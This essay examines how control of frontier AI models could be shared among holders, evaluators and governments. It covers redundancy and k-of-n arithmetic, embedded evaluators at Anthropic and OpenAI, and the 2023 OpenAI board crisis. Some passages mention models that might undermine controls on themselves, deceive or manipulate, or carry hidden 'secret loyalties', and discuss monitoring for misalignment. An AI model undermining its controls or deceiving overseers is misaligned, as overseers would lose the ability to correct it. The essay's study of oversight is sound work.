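Some of these writers stop short of calling for every model to be published. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share enough computing power to work at the frontier. He expects it to have less money than the largest companies and hopes this will lead its researchers to ideas those companies overlook. The commons would let more people train and examine advanced models, though somebody would still have to decide who could use its computers and what it published.

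Gomes would let weights circulate but put controls in the chips that run them. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an oversight body, and a chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities. This would restore the power to interfere with a model after its release, which many supporters of open weights want to abolish. Gomes recognises that governments could misuse this power for surveillance or to suppress competitors. He therefore wants remote shutdowns to require the agreement of several parties, so that no government, company or regulator could order one alone.

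## The case for several holders, staged access and outside checks

Several parties can also share control of unpublished models. People who take this middle position accept that some models are too dangerous to release, but they don't want everyone to depend on one holder's competence and honesty. They would keep more than one holder, give new models to defenders first, and let outsiders inspect what the holders do.

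### One project or several

The fullest argument against a single holder is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would happen if the United States merged its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. They focus mainly on who should train the strongest models, but a sole developer would also be the only holder of those models at first.

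Companies that fear falling behind may skimp on safety. A merger might reduce this racing, since the merged project would have no western rivals. Davidson and Hadshar expect only a modest gain, because teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can even help safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

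The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the United States. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause.

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and it would have little reason to sell its best model, because no competitor would be taking its customers. Few outsiders would have the skill to notice if its leaders gave the models "secret loyalties", hidden biases towards the interests of a small group. The project would also grow closer to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with rival companies.

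Good design might prevent some of this. Other companies could fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes separating the people who measure catastrophic risks from the people who manage them, and planning for a theft of the weights or a power grab from inside. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful. A company with competitors must sell access to survive, but a monopoly has to sell it only as long as the rules last.

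They find it unclear whether merging AI projects into one would improve information security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would attract more determined thieves and might have more staff than the companies it replaced. In a comment, one of them imagines the government merging three laboratories of 100 employees each into a crash programme with a staff of 1,000. The programme would need one good security department instead of three, but more than three times as many people could leak something. The government could also protect several companies without merging them.

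Davidson and Hadshar conclude, very tentatively, that centralising would do more harm than good. They list several ways they could be wrong, including in how they compare the dangers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept their whole account of concentrated power and still prefer a single project if it made that catastrophe less likely.

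### More projects, more chances of disaster

A commenter on the forum version of the essay gave the best reply, which applies Bostrom's urn to AI projects. Each project that builds AGI draws a ball, and some of the balls are misaligned systems. The commenter thinks one bad draw would do more harm than a good one could repair, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them, and therefore favors as few draws as possible.

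If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this danger grows with the number of projects even if every project estimates the risk correctly.

The commenter makes a similar calculation for theft. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, they have to divide their effort, so their chance of success at each might fall to 33%, but their chance of succeeding at least once would be 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance of theft from each fell to about 21%.

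Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it, or by running experiments that convinced everyone that ordinary training makes models seek power. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable methods to competitors, and had seen no sign of companies competing to be the safest.

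As with the unilateralist's curse, both arguments are weaker if the projects are similar, because a sixth company that succeeds or fails along with the rest adds little to the danger or to the chance of a good outcome. If the projects differ, which argument is stronger may change over time. Davidson thinks that the best project matters more now, but that the worst could matter more once AI can design weapons that threaten civilisation. In a later exchange, Davidson still preferred two projects to one, but also preferred two to six.

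### One project with several owners

A single project could also divide control among several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models such a project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would found it with eight other countries: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to chip supply. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside it.

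Votes would depend on equity, which the plan divides as follows:

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules on training | 10%, half of it in equal shares and half by population |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, for sale in stages |

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends fixing each country's voting power in advance. If votes depended on population, a country might multiply its votes by creating digital citizens.

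Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of its eight partners.

The founders' rule matters because companies could buy equity but not votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Only the founders' rule would then restrain it, but the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves that rule out.

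The founders would also share physical control. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. This is k-of-n control, in which at least k of n parties must agree to an action. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than a model in use, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run them. The switches would be more useful if the American government seized a running system, but they would also give more governments a way to cut off everyone who relied on it.

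Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its power. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Important decisions needed 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40%.

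The AGI plan follows the same sequence. It calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But a satellite network gave the United States no means of overruling its partners. If the United States had a working AGI in its own data centres, it might see no need to renegotiate, and its partners would be asking it to give up power when they had least to offer. Forethought presents the plan as a tentative best guess, and its author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

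### Using the delay

However many holders there are, they cannot keep a dangerous ability scarce forever, because matching it keeps getting cheaper, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

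Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Hospitals and power companies can change their security practices, and governments can pay for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for this kind of resilience.

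Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay open releases of new abilities and having researchers forecast an ability before any model has it, so that preparation can start earlier. She accepts restriction for this limited purpose but opposes trying to prevent the spread indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and oppressive. She also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control.

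The short buffer is a serious problem. If open models trail closed ones by about three months, as Raschka estimates, a software company may have time to repair a browser, but nobody can develop a vaccine or replace a power grid's control systems in that time. Work on those defences would have to begin earlier, based on a forecast.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, used staged access to give cybersecurity defenders a head start. Including providers of critical software made sense because each can protect many people. If the maker of an operating system uses the model to find and fix a flaw, millions of people get the fix in their next update without using the model themselves.

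Staged access does less for organisations with unusual software. A small water company that wrote its own control program twenty years ago gains little from a safer operating system if the program itself has a flaw. Unless someone with early access helps the company, its engineers will get a comparable model on the same day as its attackers.

Choosing the users also gives the holder power over them. A security firm that has built its work around a restricted model has good reason not to offend the company that can remove it from the list of approved users. The list also limits access only if it is enforced, and outsiders did gain unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. A government that wants influence over the model may demand a say in who is on the list.

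### Inspectors inside the companies

Approved customers can see what a model can do, but not how its holder trains it or uses it internally. Until recently, outside evaluators saw little more. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Testing only finished models can also miss problems that start earlier. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside an AI developer can watch those earlier stages.

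In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of its own staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies announced their terms that autumn, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Access | Holder's power over the reports |
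|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks, within an agreed scope | The same |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Separately agreed scopes | The same |

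Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower task of checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, who have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

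NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise.

One term partly makes up for the narrow scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo could not do this, readers of a report that mentioned no danger could not tell whether the evaluators had looked and found none or had been unable to look.

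### What METR found at Anthropic

Before the new arrangement, METR had agreed to review part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

They agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring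 look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's next investigation was more thorough, but the public saw less of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

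METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. This is plausible, since competitors could use evidence about how a company speeds up its research. But the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

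The investigation still revealed things that Anthropic's public report had not. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

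### Whether an inspector can stop a holder

METR could publish its disagreement about the threshold, but the announced terms did not let it halt a training run or block a release. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to a public authority that can penalise the bank. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

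Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it inspects. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if held to the standard of independence for an accountant's audit.

METR depends less on Anthropic for money. It took no payment for the eleven-week investigation, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Donations can pay for more inspectors but cannot give them legal powers. METR also works at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could leave the same danger undetected at both.

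Evaluators add some risk, because anyone who learns a holder's secrets becomes another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

The limits of inspection are clearest when the holder's leaders are the problem. Suppose evaluators work at the company whose chief executive wants to use its model against a parliamentary inquiry. They might notice that someone has turned off the safeguards, and fear of discovery might deter the chief executive from trying. But the chief executive could end their access first, or claim that the incriminating passage is confidential. Employees might warn the evaluators, though OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute over handling sensitive information,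 could make others hesitate.

If evaluators are allowed to tell the public that they have lost access, their removal can warn others, who then have to respond. A regulator might suspend the company's licence, or, under an arrangement like the proposed AGI project, foreign governments might refuse to help decrypt the weights. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such power. They can make a failing holder easier to recognise and perhaps more cautious, but they cannot stop one that is willing to ignore them.

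## Whether more holders make failure rarer

Evaluators can warn the public that a holder is failing, but the holder's customers can act on the warning only if someone else has a model they can use, which is a good reason to want several holders. Reliability engineers have long studied when a spare part makes an aircraft or a nuclear plant safer, and much of their arithmetic also applies to AI models.

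### Service and containment

Engineers usually deal with a single point of failure, such as the only generator in a hospital, by adding redundancy, meaning extra parts that can do the same job. Two generators form a parallel system, which works as long as at least one part does. The links of a chain form a series system, which fails as soon as any link breaks. If a system has n parts and each fails independently with probability p, the system's chance of failing is:

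- p^n for a parallel system
- 1 − (1 − p)^n for a series system

When several organisations hold copies of the same model, a customer who loses one holder can go to another, but a thief needs only one copy. In reliability terms, the holders are a parallel system for service and a series system for containment.

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of going out of service and a separate 5% chance of leaking the weights. These are round numbers, not estimates for any real company. With three independent holders instead of one, the chance of losing all of them in the same year falls from 5% to 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, but the chance of at least one leak rises from 5% to 14.3%. To bring that back to 5%, each holder would have to cut its risk of a leak to about 1.7%. With 100 holders, a leak would be 99.4% likely, which for containment is almost the same as publishing the weights.

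Three companies that each train their own model are in a slightly better position, because a thief who steals one model doesn't get the other two. But if all three models can help someone design a pathogen, the thief needs to steal only one.

Extra holders protect service only if customers can switch between them in practice. The engineer Marc Brooker (2019) lists four conditions for redundancy to help. The system must be able to run with a part missing, distinguish healthy parts from unhealthy ones, and return to full redundancy afterwards. The added complexity must also not reduce availability by more than the spare parts increase it.

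If one AI holder fails, the others could struggle to take over its work, because computing power is scarce. If three equal holders each use 80% of their chips and one shuts down, the other two would need 120% of their chips to serve everyone. To absorb the loss, each would have to keep a third of its chips idle or use them for work it could drop. Telling healthy holders from unhealthy ones may be harder still. Customers notice at once when a server stops, but a secretly altered model keeps answering, so customers have no reason to leave.

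### Causes that holders share

The figure of 1 in 8,000 assumes that the three holders fail independently. The real risk can be much higher if there is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts at once. The NASA engineer Harry Jones points out in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025) that adding spare parts cannot bring the risk of total failure below the risk of a common-cause failure.

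The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for this. It splits each part's chance of failure, Q, into (1 − β)Q from its own causes and βQ from a shared cause that disables every part at once. The chance that n parallel parts all fail is then roughly βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n. If a tenth of each holder's outages have a shared cause, β is 10%, and the 5% risk divides into 4.5% from the holder's own causes and 0.5% from the shared cause.

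| Holders | All out of service, independent causes only | All out of service, β = 10% | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 18.5% |

With shared causes, three holders are about forty times as likely to fail together as the simple calculation suggests. Most of the benefit comes from the second holder. A fourth hardly improves service at all, but it adds about four percentage points to the risk of a leak. (The last column assumes that leaks are independent. If a tenth of them also had a shared cause, the figure for three holders would be 13.3%.)

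A β of 10% is reasonable for machines. Jones writes that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give a range of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and more where parts share a design, an environment or maintenance. Engineers can also estimate β by grading a system from A to E on eight features. Under the scores in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), β ranges from 0.1% for the best possible grades to 30% for the worst. At 30%, the probability of three holders failing together would be 1.5%.

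AI holders are too few and too young for anyone to measure their β, but it could easily be above 10%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so one order from Washington could stop all three. Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, reportedly because of a government directive. Holders that rent servers from the same cloud company all depend on its power supply, its security and its willingness to keep them as customers. Holders that buy the same supplier's chips could all be affected by one design flaw.

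Copies of the same model also share its faults. Spacecraft designers often install three or four identical computers that vote on each output. But Prokop (2022) observes in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* that these computers usually run the same software, so a software fault normally affects all of them at once.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every part. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses a finer model that separates events disabling two parts from events disabling three. If half of the shared causes hit all three AI holders and the other half hit only two, the chance of total loss drops from 0.51% to 0.28%. The choice of model matters more in large groups. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of a system with 30 parts, all with the same β of 20% for any pair. The average number of parts lost in the first breakdown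 ranged from 1.2 to 6, depending on the model.

A holder that shares nothing with the others therefore reduces the risk much more than another similar one. Two similar holders with a β of 10% fail together 0.70% of the time. Adding a third that is completely separate, with the same 5% risk, cuts the chance of losing all three to 0.035%, about a fifteenth of the risk with three similar holders. A company in another country with its own data centres might be almost this separate, though it may still buy the same chips.

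Nuclear plants provide some evidence that separation works. The NRC's records contain 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021, and in a preliminary review only about 10% involved similar parts in different reactor units. But equipment that looks different can share a part. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals pumps failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

### Dividing control over one model

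Several parties can also share authority over a single model without each having a copy, as in the k-of-n control planned for the international AGI project. The two extremes are a parallel system, where k is 1, and a series system, where k is n. In *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, NASA's Tim Adams gives the example of a system with three parts that are each 90% reliable. The system is 99.9% reliable if it needs only one working part, 97.2% if it needs two, and 72.9% if it needs all three.

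The same formula gives the risk of abuse. If each of n parties independently has probability p of going bad, the chance that at least k of them do is the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties out of n.

Suppose the chief executive who wants to turn off a model's safeguards and search politicians' emails now needs approval from two of three parties: the company, a regulator and a foreign government. Each has an independent 5% chance of going bad. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance that all three do is 0.0125%, so the risk of abuse is 0.725%. If each also has a separate 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to approve anything, the risk of deadlock is also 0.725%, because two approvals are impossible when two or more parties are missing.

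| Approvals needed | Risk of abuse | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring two approvals out of three cuts both risks to about a seventh of what they are with one party, which no number of copies can do. A theorem in *The Reliability of K Out of N Systems* also implies that, when the parties are fairly reliable, a group whose members differ in reliability does better than a group of equally reliable members with the same average. For example, making one of the three parties incorruptible would lower the risk of abuse to 0.25%, while spreading the same total improvement evenly over all three would lower it only to 0.33%.

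Shared causes weaken this arrangement too. Under the AGI project's six-of-nine rule, if each government again has a 5% risk of going bad and the risks are fully independent, the chance of six going bad is about one in a million. If a tenth of each government's risk came from something that corrupted all nine, the chance would be at least 1 in 200. The nine founders would be close allies of the United States, so they might well go along with an American president who wanted to misuse the model.

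Divided control is also practical only for rare decisions, such as lifting safeguards, copying the weights or publishing them. The holders could not vote on each of the millions of requests a hosted model answers in a day.

### Can an organisation avoid accidents?

People in organisations, unlike pumps in a plant, know that they have backups and behave differently because of them. They also make changes without recording them and misunderstand one another. Sociologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether good management can overcome these problems.

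The pessimistic side starts from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), which grew out of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argues that a major accident becomes almost inevitable in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, whatever safety measures its managers take. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

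Backup arrangements between AI holders could have both properties. Imagine that a faulty update to one holder's misuse filter blocks thousands of honest customers. Their software automatically switches to a second holder, whose servers overload. The software of both holders' customers then switches to a third, which overloads too. Each customer's backup plan was sensible, but together the plans turned a small fault into a general outage.

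The optimists studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these researchers recommend:

- several independent channels for communicating, deciding and acting
- authority for the people closest to a danger
- a strong safety culture
- constant training, including simulated failures
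- learning from accidents and near misses

The two sides disagree about redundancy. High-reliability researchers think that people and equipment with overlapping functions can make a system dependable even when its individual parts are not. Perrow's followers reply that every extra part makes the system more complex and harder to understand.

Perrow and the high-reliability researchers also disagree about who should decide in an emergency. Perrow thought that complex systems need people on the spot to use their judgement, that tightly coupled ones need quick obedience to a central authority, and that no organisation can do both well. High-reliability researchers answer that, with enough training, local staff will decide as the centre would have wanted. An AI holder has to decide whether a night-shift engineer who sees weights leaving the building may shut down the model alone. Waiting for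 two of three parties to agree could take hours. One solution is to let any single party stop the model but require two to restart it or lift its safeguards. This lets each party shut the model down quickly in an emergency, but it also lets any one of them interrupt service.

Neither side has strong evidence. Perrow's argument rests mainly on studies of accidents, and it is hard to refute because his supporters can always say that a complex system with a clean record has not failed yet. Bourrier (2011) explains that the high-reliability researchers decided at the outset which organisations counted as highly reliable. Studying only successful organisations can't show that their habits caused the success, since others with the same habits may have failed. Bourrier also notes that each theory covers few cases, and that Perrow was very strict about which accidents fitted his theory.

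Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, conclude that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. These findings seem especially hard to transfer to AI companies. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise the same landings for years, but an AI company's staff have to learn the dangers of a new model every few months. A service can also be reliable without being safe, as when a host promptly answers every request, including a terrorist's.

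### When a backup makes things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in 2004, that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: extra parts can introduce hidden faults that disable the whole system, people may work less carefully when they have backups, and they may take bigger risks because they feel safe.

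Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's comparison with jet engines. A second engine can keep a plane in the air if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes 40% of engine failures destroy the plane. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing (real engines are far safer), the plane would crash 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

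A leak from one AI holder could have the same effect as the engine fire if a frightened government responded by suspending every holder. Suppose any leak has a 10% chance of leading to such an order. With the earlier figures and a β of 10%, the risk of a total loss of service is then 5.5% with one holder, 1.7% with two, 1.9% with three and 2.3% with four. Two holders would be best even for someone who cared only about service. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, three would be best.

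Each additional AI holder needs engineers and security staff who can access the weights, and one of them may be dishonest. In one database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the thefts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*.

Sagan calls the second problem "social shirking". It could easily affect the people who approve requests under k-of-n control, since each may assume that the others have read the documents. A two-of-three group does worse than one careful approver with a 5% error rate once each member wrongly approves more than about 13.5% of bad requests. If carelessness pushed that figure to 30%, the group would approve 21.6% of bad requests.

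Sagan's example of overconfidence is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The joint had a second ring in case the first leaked, but the cold had affected both. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer wanted to postpone the launch, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that the people who made the decision were following rules under which NASA had gradually come to accept abnormal risks. Sagan objects that this doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time. A hospital that has contracts with three holders of AI models might similarly stop training its staff to work without a model, and then be helpless if one government order stopped all three.

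Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that these effects exist but points out that nobody has data on how strong they are. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn shows how much the result changes if each newcomer instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards work as a parallel system, the force as a whole has these chances of success:

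| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer multiplies by 0.85 | Each newcomer multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards provide no security under Sagan's assumption but excellent security under the others. Bunn finds Sagan's assumption less plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards have become worthless. He adds that a larger force can protect itself better against traitors, because it has enough people to require that nobody does a critical job alone, and because one traitor among twenty guards does less harm than one among five.

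Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation of a guard force. With infiltration by terrorists, security fell as the force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence alone didn't reduce security, but it kept the system close to the point where an infiltrator could do serious damage. The result depends heavily on the assumed link between supervision and infiltration. In the conference version, Ghaffarzadegan made infiltration twenty times as likely once the force was 20% larger than its managers could supervise. When supervision grew with the force, security reached the desired level.

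AI holders could therefore avoid some of the problems Sagan describes by expanding no faster than they can vet and supervise new staff. They could also collect the data that Bunn found missing. American nuclear sites have to undergo mock attacks, and he suggests using these to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. A regulator could test AI holders similarly, by switching off one holder without notice and counting how many of its customers were working again an hour later. It could also occasionally send each approver a request that any careful reader would refuse.

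## Leadership crises and internal conflict at the holders

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares and a lawsuit against OpenAI have revealed much about how the two companies are run and what happens when their leaders fall out.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. A nonprofit has no owners, so investors could not outvote the directors. The directors could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was failing the organisation's mission of benefiting humanity. The board had six members: Sam Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. McCauley later testified that she had thought the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

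OpenAI's directors came to doubt that Altman was keeping them informed. As an example, former director Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She attributed his dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" that included resisting the board's oversight, rather than to any single cause.

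Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said in a sworn pretrial deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that removing Altman had not been feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with him. At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those directors, in a self-deleting email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

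On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman as directors. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, briefly took over. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, but much of the company threatened to leave, and the vast majority signed a letter supporting Altman's return. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

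Microsoft made the threat credible. It had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied much of its computing power, and Reuters reports that it proposed to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. The directors still had the legal right to run OpenAI, but they might soon have lost almost all of its staff.

The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. A board with a duty to humanity has to be able to take this position, or anyone who can wreck the company can overrule the board by threatening to do so. But destroying OpenAI would probably not have stopped the work, because many of the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, with no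 nonprofit board above them.

Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter to try to save the company. Altman returned after five days, and McCauley and Toner left the board. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He called this a governance failure.

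That same weekend, the board considered handing OpenAI's leadership to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, about merging the companies. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever did not know which side approached the other first. A source told Palazzolo (*OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*) that OpenAI's board made the first approach, hoping Dario Amodei would replace Altman, and that he declined. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director who most supported the merger, but the Marketing AI Institute reports that she disputed his account of her role.

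A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would have mattered to anyone counting on two independent holders. An OpenAI customer who kept Anthropic as a backup might have found after one weekend that the same people ran both. Reliability calculations usually treat the number of holders as fixed, but a holder in trouble may merge with the company that was supposed to replace it.

The crisis caused no publicly known containment failure, abuse of control or loss of service. It came closest to loss of service, because a mass resignation would have left very few engineers to keep the models running.

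### What the 2026 trial settled

Much of this account comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and award $150 billion in damages to the nonprofit.

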